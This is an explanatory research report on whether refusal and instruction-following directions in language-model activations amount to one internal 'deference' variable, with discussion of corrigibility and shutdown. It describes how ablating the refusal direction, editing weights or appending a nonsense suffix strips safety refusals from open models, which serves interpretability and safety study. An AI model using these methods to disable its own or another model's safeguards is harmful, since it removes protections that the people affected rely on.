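# Do single-direction findings for refusal and instruction-following support a unified concept of deference in language models?

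## What it would mean for deference to be one internal variable

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions and decline requests that could cause harm. The assistant will keep an answer to fifty words if a user asks it to, and it may abandon a correct answer if a user insists on a wrong one. Deference, in the general sense, is a disposition to let a human's instruction or correction determine what the model does when other considerations favor something else.

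Two findings often come up in discussions of whether deference could be a single variable inside the network. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. Heo and colleagues found a direction that predicts whether a response will satisfy an instruction. Each group made a claim about the behaviour it measured, so extending these findings to deference in general is an inference that needs its own evidence.

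### Reading and changing activations

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream carries what early layers compute about a request to later layers, so researchers look there for what drives a model's behaviour.

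A direction is a unit vector in this space, which often has more than a thousand dimensions. How far an activation x extends along a direction d is a single number, the projection:

α = x · d

The activation then splits into two parts, α times d and a remainder at right angles to d. Measuring α is useful if networks represent features such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions, with α encoding how strongly the feature is present. Braun (2025) describes this hypothesis in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun finds abundant evidence for the weak version, which covers only some features, but judges the strong version, which covers all or nearly all of them, almost certainly false for transformer language models. So even if a model represents deference, we can't assume that it does so along a line.

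Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is their dot product. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. When it is not 0, moving an activation along one direction also changes its projection on the other. Braun calls such features entangled and cites earlier work in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, even though positive sentiment and compliance are different concepts.

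The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. One runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and subtracts the average activations:

r = mean of x over A − mean of x over B

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction. What the two sets share roughly cancels out, leaving the differences between them, including accidental ones. If the prompts that elicit deference also happen to be politer than the others, r will be partly a politeness direction.

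Researchers can intervene on a direction r in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of r to the activations x, giving x + c·r, to make a behaviour more likely. Directional ablation removes the component of x along r, giving x − (x · d)d, where d is r scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and every token, so that later layers could not restore the component. Steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour requires the direction.

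A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether the coming answer will comply. They often score it by AUROC, a measure of how well a predictor ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations carry the information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

Interventions have problems too, since steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular prompts. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict when steering would work, using six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, they divided the squared length of the difference in means by the total variance within the two sets.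 This signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering moved the model's answers. In artificial activations built with a known true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that these are correlations on multiple-choice questions, so they do not show that a higher ratio causes steering to work. Still, they make it risky to conclude much from a failed steering experiment, because the model may have the concept and the prompts may have been too messy to isolate it.

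### Four behaviours under one word

"Deference" covers at least four behaviours that an experimenter would measure in quite different ways.

A model can satisfy a stated constraint, such as writing three paragraphs, avoiding the letter e, or answering in French. Usually nobody's interests conflict in these cases, and failure tends to look more like carelessness than defiance.

A language model can yield to a user on a question of fact. For example, the model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user says it is Sydney, and the model agrees. Most people would count this as a fault, unlike following a formatting rule.

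A model can obey the developer's policy over the user's wish. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a system of authority levels in which the letter and spirit of higher-level instructions take priority when instructions conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard safety boundary takes priority. A user's request can also override a developer's policy. A user who asks for a mocking "roast" of himself should generally get one, because the policy against abuse has less authority than his request.

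Finally, a model can accept correction, including retraining and shutdown. Anthropic puts this first in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. This requirement is narrower than obedience, because a model could refuse a task without obstructing the people who want to retrain it.

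Refusal is hard to classify under this scheme. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into categories that require refusal or a safer kind of completion. A model that follows this rule and refuses a request for help building a bomb defies the user but defers to the company that wrote the rule. A direction that controls refusal could therefore count as a deference direction or an anti-deference direction, depending on whose instruction is meant. Anyone who treats the refusal finding as evidence about deference has to specify whose.

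### Natural abstraction and corrigibility

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learning systems converge on the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. For example, the positions of the molecules in a box of gas are very complicated, but almost everything that matters at a distance can be summarised by a few numbers such as temperature, and any competent learner should find those numbers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a related theorem in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two agents who predict the same pair of observations equally well but explain them with different hidden variables. For the first agent to be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever his is, hers must meet two conditions. The observations must be independent of each other given her variable (mediation), and either observation alone must be enough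 to determine it (redundancy). Redundancy is required because the second agent might use either observation as his hidden variable, so hers must be recoverable from each. Temperature qualifies because it can be measured from either of two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium.

By analogy, deference would be natural in this sense only if we could infer how deferential a model is from either its response to a word limit or its response to a shutdown order. This condition is demanding, and Wentworth and Lorell note that no such variable exists for many sets of observations.

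Researchers disagree about how far networks converge. Wentworth and Lorell see ample evidence of convergence, such as the success of merging separately trained networks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far the idea of a shared representation of reality holds, although models with similar training tasks do sometimes converge. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a weaker claim, modelled on the way sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. It proposes that systems converge when they face similar pressures, and that the result may not survive a change of architecture or training. This weaker claim seems to fit chat assistants better, since most go through similar post-training, and a deference direction found in many of them might reflect that shared training. The two findings about directions bear more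 directly on whether deference is unified within one model than on whether different models converge.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for the system. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the term's original definition, in which a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. These incentives make corrigibility hard to achieve, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it after being switched off. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the changes should come through designated channels, so a corrigible system need not accept modification by just any user. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go furthest by proposing to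 make corrigibility a model's only overriding goal. They include "unconditional deference" to shutdown, modification and changes of goal among its essential features.

Potham and Harms's examples show how far corrigibility can differ from what chat models learn as good behaviour. In one, a principal (the person the system serves) orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms mark that agent as not corrigible. They give the same verdict on an agent that is told to throw away the food in a pantry but donates the tins to a food bank. In their training text, they replace the word "corrigibility" with an invented one, "anapartistic", because language models associate the ordinary word with ethical reasoning and balancing several parties' concerns. If they are right, the concept models already associate with the word is not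 the one safety researchers want. Researchers also dispute whether corrigibility is a natural concept.

*Convergence of abstractions* describes a hope that, if a system's model of the world accurately represents human values, engineers could build a comparatively simple optimiser that "points" to that representation as its target. Deference might be an attractive target instead, since it is arguably much simpler than human values as a whole. Potham and Harms list steering towards corrigible behaviour, and finding the circuits behind it, among the techniques they want to test. If deference were a single learned concept, developers could monitor one number, and training a model to respect small instructions might also make it readier to accept shutdown. But anyone with access to the weights could also remove every kind of deference at once by targeting that variable. If deference is four separate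 mechanisms, developers can't infer from a model's excellent record on word limits that it would accept shutdown.

### Four tests for a single variable

What would count as evidence for a single variable? Four results together would make a strong case:

1. A probe that researchers trained on one kind of deference predicts the other kinds too, clearly above chance and without retraining.
2. Steering along the direction raises all the kinds.
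3. Ablating the direction lowers all of them.
4. Abilities that have nothing to do with deference, such as arithmetic or fluent prose, survive both interventions.

This standard is the report's own, based on the methods of the papers it discusses. Arditi and colleagues, for example, combined steering and ablation with a check for side effects, but they studied only refusal.

The tests guard against different mistakes. Probes could transfer because of an incidental similarity between the datasets, such as prompt length or difficulty, and the interventions help to rule that out. Ablation could lower every kind of deference by damaging the model's ability to read its instructions, in which case the fourth test should fail. Passing the first test but failing the third would suggest that the model represents something common to all four behaviours but that the behaviours do not depend on it.

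The second and third tests also need scenarios that isolate one kind of deference at a time. When a user and a developer want opposite things, no intervention can make the model defer more to both. The experimenter has to decide in advance whose instruction counts, or almost any change in refusals could be interpreted as a success.

### Why related directions can still be separate

A small calculation shows how to read partial results. Suppose that two directions in a plane, the unit vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), drive obedience to policy and acceptance of correction, respectively. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so the angle between them is 60 degrees.

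Ablating a subtracts the component of b along a, which is 0.5, and leaves (0, 0.866). So b keeps 0.866 of its length and 75% of its squared length. An activation that extended one unit along b before the ablation still extends 0.75 along it afterwards. The share of squared length that survives is one minus the square of the cosine between a and b. Ablation therefore removes more than half only when the cosine exceeds about 0.71, and at a cosine of 0.9 it leaves 19%.

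Steering makes the evidence for a single variable look stronger. Adding two units of a to any activation raises its projection on b by one unit, although most of b lies outside a. Steering strongly enough along one direction can therefore change a behaviour that has a largely separate mechanism, so the second test is the easiest of the four to pass for the wrong reason.

In a space of a thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.03 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.5 would be good evidence that two directions are related but poor evidence that they are the same. Behaviour also need not change in proportion to the projection. If a model accepts correction only when the projection on b passes some threshold, losing a quarter of that projection might have no effect or might stop the model from accepting correction.

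Low cosines can also mislead. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well overall. Two research groups could therefore find deference directions with a modest cosine between them even if both were tracking the same thing, so the tests measure changes in behaviour as well as the angle.

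## The finding that one direction controls refusal

Before looking for a direction, Arditi and colleagues looked for a circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that make a chat model refuse. They described the attempt in an April 2024 post previewing their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it, so they instead studied the features that the network's components write into the residual stream.

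They now hypothesized that refusal passes through a bottleneck. They proposed that many harmful requests, on subjects as different as fraud and medical advice, produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer. The hypothesis concerns safety refusal, in which a model declines a request because safety training taught it to treat the request as harmful.

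### Choosing one vector from many

Arditi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) tested 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The developers of Qwen and Yi used fine-tuning to teach their models to refuse, while the others used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. The result therefore rests on models from several companies and two methods of safety training.

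The harmful prompts came from public safety benchmarks, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, such as to describe two benefits of going to college. The group computed one difference in means for each layer and template token. Llama-3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gave 160 candidate vectors.

To choose among them, the group used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Each model starts its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The group could therefore estimate how likely a refusal was from the probability p of those tokens at the start of the answer, without generating the whole answer. They converted p to log-odds:

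refusal metric = log(p / (1 − p))

The metric is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. For each candidate, they averaged it over the harmful prompts while ablating that candidate, then picked the candidate with the lowest average. The winner also had to meet three conditions:

- Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts had to bring the average metric above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.
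- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may encode the word "I" itself, and removing it would block the word without touching whatever leads the model to refuse.

Most of the chosen vectors came from the middle of the network, such as layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, though in Qwen 72B the best one came from layer 62 of 80. Some passed the selection test by much more than others. Adding the vector brought the average metric on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to near certainty of a refusal, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, slightly better than even odds of one.

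### Removing the direction and adding it

The group then tested each chosen vector on prompts that had not been used to find it. They tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. They scored each answer twice, once by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by using a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the content as safe or unsafe.

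Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of these requests. Ablation lowered refusal across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two scores can differ because an answer may be safe without containing a refusal phrase. For example, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained why the Earth is round when asked for irrefutable evidence that it is flat.

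To test steering, the group added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused many that they would normally answer. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B ordinarily lists benefits such as flexibility and relief from back pain. With the vector added, its response was that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

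These excuses are absurd, but in every example that Arditi and colleagues print, the steered model's stated reason is that the request is harmful, illegal or unethical, never that it lacks the information or has been ordered not to answer. The examples all come from Gemma 7B, so they can't establish what the vector represents in general, but they are more consistent with a vector derived from harmful prompts than with a general command to refuse.

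After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still repeat one of its own refusal sentences when asked, which suggests that ablation doesn't just prevent the model from writing "I cannot".

They also found some evidence that the direction matters when nobody edits the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, a certain nonsense string stops the model from refusing when appended to a harmful request. The string lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. With the string present, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended mainly to the string instead of the request. This analysis covers only one string and one small model, but it links the direction to changes in refusal caused by the input alone.

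### What ablation leaves intact

If a direction controls only refusal, removing it should leave a model's other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent in the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation, and ran standard benchmarks on the edited models. MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, ARC tests school science, GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

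| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes on the first three benchmarks are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception among the 13 models is Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8. But TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Llama-3 70B's score, for example, fell from 61.8 to 59.5.

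Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA comes close to the kinds of questions that models refuse, since its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. One of them is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B answered that the government does not do this, while the edited model gave reasons why a government might conceal the truth.

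That second answer is a small example of a model yielding to a user on a question of fact, which is one of the behaviours that "deference" covers. If it is typical, removing the refusal direction makes a model defer less to its developer's policy and more to its user's false beliefs. Removing a general deference direction should not have opposite effects on the two. But TruthfulQA doesn't measure yielding to users, and a two-point drop has many possible explanations, so this evidence justifies running the experiment but doesn't establish the effect.

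In another small test, the group gave the original and edited versions of Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which they would accept. The edited version rejected the same three as the original, although its reasons made little sense. At least in this example, the model could still identify which requests call for refusal after losing most of its tendency to refuse them.

Subtracting the vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablating it but disturbed ordinary text more. On Llama-3 8B's own answers to harmless prompts, cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. This is probably because activations on harmless prompts already project weakly on the direction, so ablation removes little, while subtraction pushes them to values that the model doesn't normally encounter.

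### What "necessary", "sufficient" and "single" mean

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, using these words more loosely than in logic to summarise two experiments. They call it necessary because the models rarely refused harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, though the rest of the network still had to work for the model to produce the refusal.

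The evidence that refusal requires this direction has an exception. When the group kept Llama-2's default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, the edited Llama-2 models still withheld harmful answers in most cases. The edited Qwen models did not, even with Llama-2's prompt. The group could not fully explain the difference but suspects that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions. If so, an explicit instruction can restore refusal after ablation, perhaps through a mechanism that doesn't use the direction.

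Selection weakens the evidence for sufficiency. A candidate direction qualified only if it induced refusal on the validation prompts, so it's not very surprising that the selected directions induced refusal on other harmless prompts. But in the earlier version described in the preview post, the group chose each direction only by how well ablating it suppressed refusal, and adding it still produced refusals. The two effects therefore seem to go together even when the selection rule doesn't require both.

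The experiments show that one direction is enough to control most refusals, but they don't rule out others. The procedure kept only the best of 160 candidates, so it doesn't show how many different directions would have worked. Later researchers have found several distinct directions that control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal, though steering along them has much the same effect.

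The preview post also argues for a single dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, without using labels. In the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B, the first such direction alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. The post calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. That seems overstated, because the first component will run between any two well-separated clusters, however many dimensions the behaviour depends on.

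### An existence proof

The researchers present their paper as an existence proof for such a direction. They say that their method of extracting it relies on heuristics and is probably not the best one, and they consider every one of their measures of a model's coherence flawed in some way. They also warn that the finding may not generalise to untested models, especially larger ones and the proprietary systems of the time. In the preview post, they question whether it will hold for future models, which developers may fine-tune by different methods.

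"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" makes no claim about what the direction means. The paper uses "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and says it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something people have no word for. It is hard to tell from the experiment, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and usually answered the harmless ones. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, so it could track either harm or refusal. Later work suggests that models encode the two separately.

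One of the group's own experiments sharpens the ambiguity. The group took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models, which have not been trained to be assistants and do not refuse harmful requests. The base models' activations already aligned with these directions much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a representation that the model had learned from ordinary text. In a base model, that representation can hardly be a decision to refuse.

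If the direction predates any training in how to treat users and developers, it probably didn't begin as a representation of whose instructions to follow, which is a problem for a theory of deference. Safety training may have given it that role later, but Arditi and colleagues didn't test for it. They never asked the models to accept a correction or to choose between two parties.

### The same direction in other languages

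A direction extracted from English prompts might depend on something about English, such as the words people usually use in harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating the prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Thai and Yoruba. They used newer models than the original study used, including Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, and tested each language on 572 harmful requests.

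Ablating the refusal direction extracted from English made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages. Ablating directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai also worked across languages, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in those where the models had originally refused reliably. Adding the directions reduced compliance, often to zero. The directions from different languages were close to parallel, which explains why a direction extracted from one language worked in others.

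Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language that safety training never really covered.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures to refuse in some languages to how poorly the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. Two languages can share the same refusal direction, but if the two groups of prompts lie closer together along it in one language, fewer requests trigger a refusal there. On a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are, Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Separation can't be the full explanation, because the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful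 requests in German, even though it scored lower there than in Yoruba (0.32). Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that form a compact cluster close to the harmless ones.

The result with translated requests is the best evidence that the refusal direction captures something more abstract than wording. Deference could be tested by ablation in the same way. But the translated requests all ask for the same harmful things, so the experiment changes the language but not the reason for refusing. A deference direction would have to work across much larger changes, such as from obeying a policy to accepting a correction.

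### Refusal in models that reason first

The models in the original study begin their answer immediately after the prompt, so whatever determines a refusal must be present by the first word. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can be many sentences long. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) asked whether refusal happens before or during the chain of thought. They studied four open models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts.

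For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain five answers, which they scored from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the chain made the answers much more consistent, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in the DeepSeek model based on Llama, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B.

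For some prompts that the DeepSeek model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, its decision depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. In one case, it refused in all 15 trials when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking it for the information, but nearly always complied when the reasoning began as if the model were trying to work out the answer for itself. The two sentences meant almost the same thing, but only the first mentioned another person making a request. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the outcome was determined gradually over the chain of reasoning.

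Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in these models. Ablating it increased compliance in all four, but less reliably than in the earlier chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, GPT-OSS-20B's average compliance score after ablation was only 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which tokens they used to find the direction.

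Part of the difference may come from how each team extracted the direction. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts and picked the best token position. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with ones it consistently answered, and averaged over many tokens. The choice of tokens made a large difference in the Llama-based DeepSeek model, where ablation scored 0.89 with a direction from the chain of thought and 0.29 with one from the end of the prompt. A better extraction method might narrow the gap with ordinary chat models.

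Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, used the same DeepSeek model to separate the two influences. Steering against refusal reversed it in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought, in 70% when they removed it, and in 94% when the model wrote a new chain under steering. After steering stopped, the new chain alone preserved 48% of that effect.

A reasoning model also stores refusal in the text of its reasoning, which can partly restore refusal after an intervention on the activations has removed it. This weakens the claim that refusal depends on a single bottleneck. It also means that a monitor that measures deference as a single number at the end of the prompt could miss a change that happens 20 sentences into the reasoning.

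### Newer and larger models

Several papers from 2026 reproduce the basic effect in more recent chat models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a refusal direction controls how the reply opens in three small models from the Qwen3, Gemma and Llama families. In the same paper, a direction for whether the model's answer is correct, found in Qwen3-1.7B, had no comparable causal effect, which makes the refusal result more informative.

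As a check on its method, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) confirms the original finding that removing the direction lowers refusal and steering along it raises refusal. It also tests the model on questions about hazardous knowledge. Removing the direction made refusals less likely when the model answered in its own words, but hardly changed the probability of choosing the correct letter when the same material was multiple choice. The direction thus seems to affect the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

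Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a working refusal direction in all three open models of this kind that they tested, including GPT-OSS 20B. They then asked which experts it came from. A direction taken from the output of one well-chosen expert recovered, on average, 78% of the full direction's steering effect. When the single-expert direction had to come from the same layer and token position as the full direction, it recovered only 54%.

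The experts that were most active on harmful prompts did not reliably give the best steering directions. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the network and does not come from one unified mechanism. This is consistent with the original finding because the residual stream is a running sum, so many components can add to the same direction. Even if someone found a shared direction for deference, several separate mechanisms could be contributing to it.

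*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) examines the question in an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model in the original study. All of this work uses models with public weights because researchers need access to the activations. There is no known published replication on a proprietary frontier system, so the limitation that Arditi and colleagues stated in 2024 still applies to those systems.

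## The instruction-following dimension and its failure to transfer between kinds of instruction

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used only harmless prompts, each containing an instruction about the form or wording of the answer. They asked whether the model's activations differ between the cases where it follows the instruction and those where it doesn't. If they differ, the researchers say that the model "knows internally" whether it will comply, which means only that something in the activations correlates with success.

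### Predicting success before the answer begins

Researchers often measure instruction-following with IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Its prompts attach different constraints to different tasks, so a probe trained on them might only learn which tasks are easier. Heo and colleagues built a more controlled version, IFEval-simple, which pairs each of 100 tasks with five types of instruction, giving 500 prompts. The types include using a keyword a certain number of times, avoiding forbidden words, and ending the answer with an exact phrase.

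Four chat models (Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-2-chat 13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini) answered these prompts. The researchers marked each answer as a success or a failure, then trained linear probes to predict the mark from activations at the first, middle or last token. The first token matters most because at that point the model has processed the prompt but hasn't generated any of the answer. The instruction-following dimension is the direction such a probe uses.

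On tasks outside their training data, the first-token probes in early layers had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. An AUROC of 0.83 means that if we pick one success and one failure at random, the probe gives the success the higher score 83% of the time. So before the model writes its answer, the activations already carry a fair amount of information about whether that answer will comply.

When the group held out a type of instruction instead of a set of tasks, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Five types might be too few for a probe to find what they have in common, so the group repeated the test on a broader set of 25 types (the appendix lists 23, in eight categories), and transfer failed again. Heo and colleagues infer that no "global" instruction-following dimension covers different types of instruction.

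The probe did not transfer from one kind of formatting or wording rule to another, let alone to something like accepting a correction. People who cite the paper for finding "the" instruction-following dimension can easily miss this.

### What the type of instruction predicts by itself

The models followed some types of instruction much more often than others. According to the paper's appendix, they satisfied keyword-frequency instructions 86% to 100% of the time, but mostly failed to avoid forbidden words or to end with the required phrase. A probe could therefore do well on unseen tasks just by recognising the type of instruction.

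Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of prompts of type A and 10% of prompts of type B, with equally many of each, and a predictor scores every A above every B. A random success comes from A 90% of the time, and a random failure comes from B 90% of the time, so the predictor scores the success above the failure in 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both come from the same type and tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Yet the predictor does not separate successes from failures within either type, and on a new type its AUROC would be 0.5.

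The table shows the same calculation applied to the success rates for the five real types. Its last column gives overall success before and after steering.

| Model | Probe's AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC from instruction type alone | Success rate, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.77 | about 0.81 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 0.83 | about 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
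| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | about 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | about 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.74 |

In all four models, knowing only the type of instruction would predict success slightly better than the probe did. Heo and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is fair only if their scores pool the five types instead of averaging a separate score for each. If they do pool them, the probe could score well on unseen tasks without detecting compliance. It may have learned that models usually follow instructions about keyword frequency and usually fail to follow instructions about forbidden words.

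The probe may have learned to detect the type of instruction instead of compliance, which would also explain why it failed to transfer. A linear probe uses whatever best separates the labels in its training data, and if success rates differ between types, instruction type would be an obvious feature to use. Even if the model had a general representation of compliance, a probe trained this way might ignore it and then fail on a new type. A better experiment would balance successes and failures within each type before training. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that this particular direction isn't general, but weaker evidence that no general direction exists.

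### Steering along the dimension

Heo and colleagues also steered along the dimension to see whether the models use it. Success rates rose by two to six percentage points in all four models, more than when they moved the activations in random directions, and answer quality did not suffer. The comparison with random directions matters because almost any disturbance changes some answers, and when many cases are borderline, a few will change from failure to success by luck.

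The direction seems to influence the output, but only slightly. On 500 prompts, a gain of two points is about ten answers, whereas ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B removed nearly all refusals. The group also trained the steering probe on the full set of prompts and tuned the strength of the intervention, both of which tend to inflate the result. Since the direction came from the same five types of instruction, the gains don't show whether it would help with a sixth.

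To work out what the dimension represents, Heo and colleagues then compared how it relates to the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the phrasing of the prompt. They found that it relates more closely to phrasing than to difficulty. Rewording a request can therefore move the activations towards "success" even when the task stays the same.

This fits with the probe's use of first-token activations. For a given prompt, these are the same however many times the model answers, so the probe can only learn which prompts tend to succeed. It could naturally pick up phrasing, but phrasing is a less natural sign of deference. A paraphrase shouldn't much affect whether a model is disposed to obey, although it could easily affect whether the model detects or correctly interprets the constraint.

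### Success and willingness

The biggest problem with inferring deference from the probe is that its training labels mark whether the model succeeded in following an instruction, and a model can be willing to follow an instruction but fail.

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a lighthouse that uses the word "harbour" at least four times. One model's plot keeps returning to the harbour because of the instruction, but the word appears only three times. The instruction has no effect on a second model, but its story happens to be set in a port and uses the word six times. The checking program marks the first model as a failure and the second as a success, which is the reverse of how a study of deference should label them.

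Models sometimes meet a format constraint by accident. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) scored models on format constraints that the prompts never mentioned. About 10% of the answers met the constraint anyway, for instance because a short reply happened to contain no commas.

To follow an instruction on purpose, a model has to detect it, interpret it, be able to carry it out, and keep doing so until the end of the answer. Willingness, if models have something like it, is only one of several factors that could differ between successes and failures. It probably varies very little in IFEval-simple, because the model has no reason to resist using a keyword. If a model is equally willing on every prompt, no probe could find its willingness from the success and failure labels, even if the activations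 represented it perfectly.

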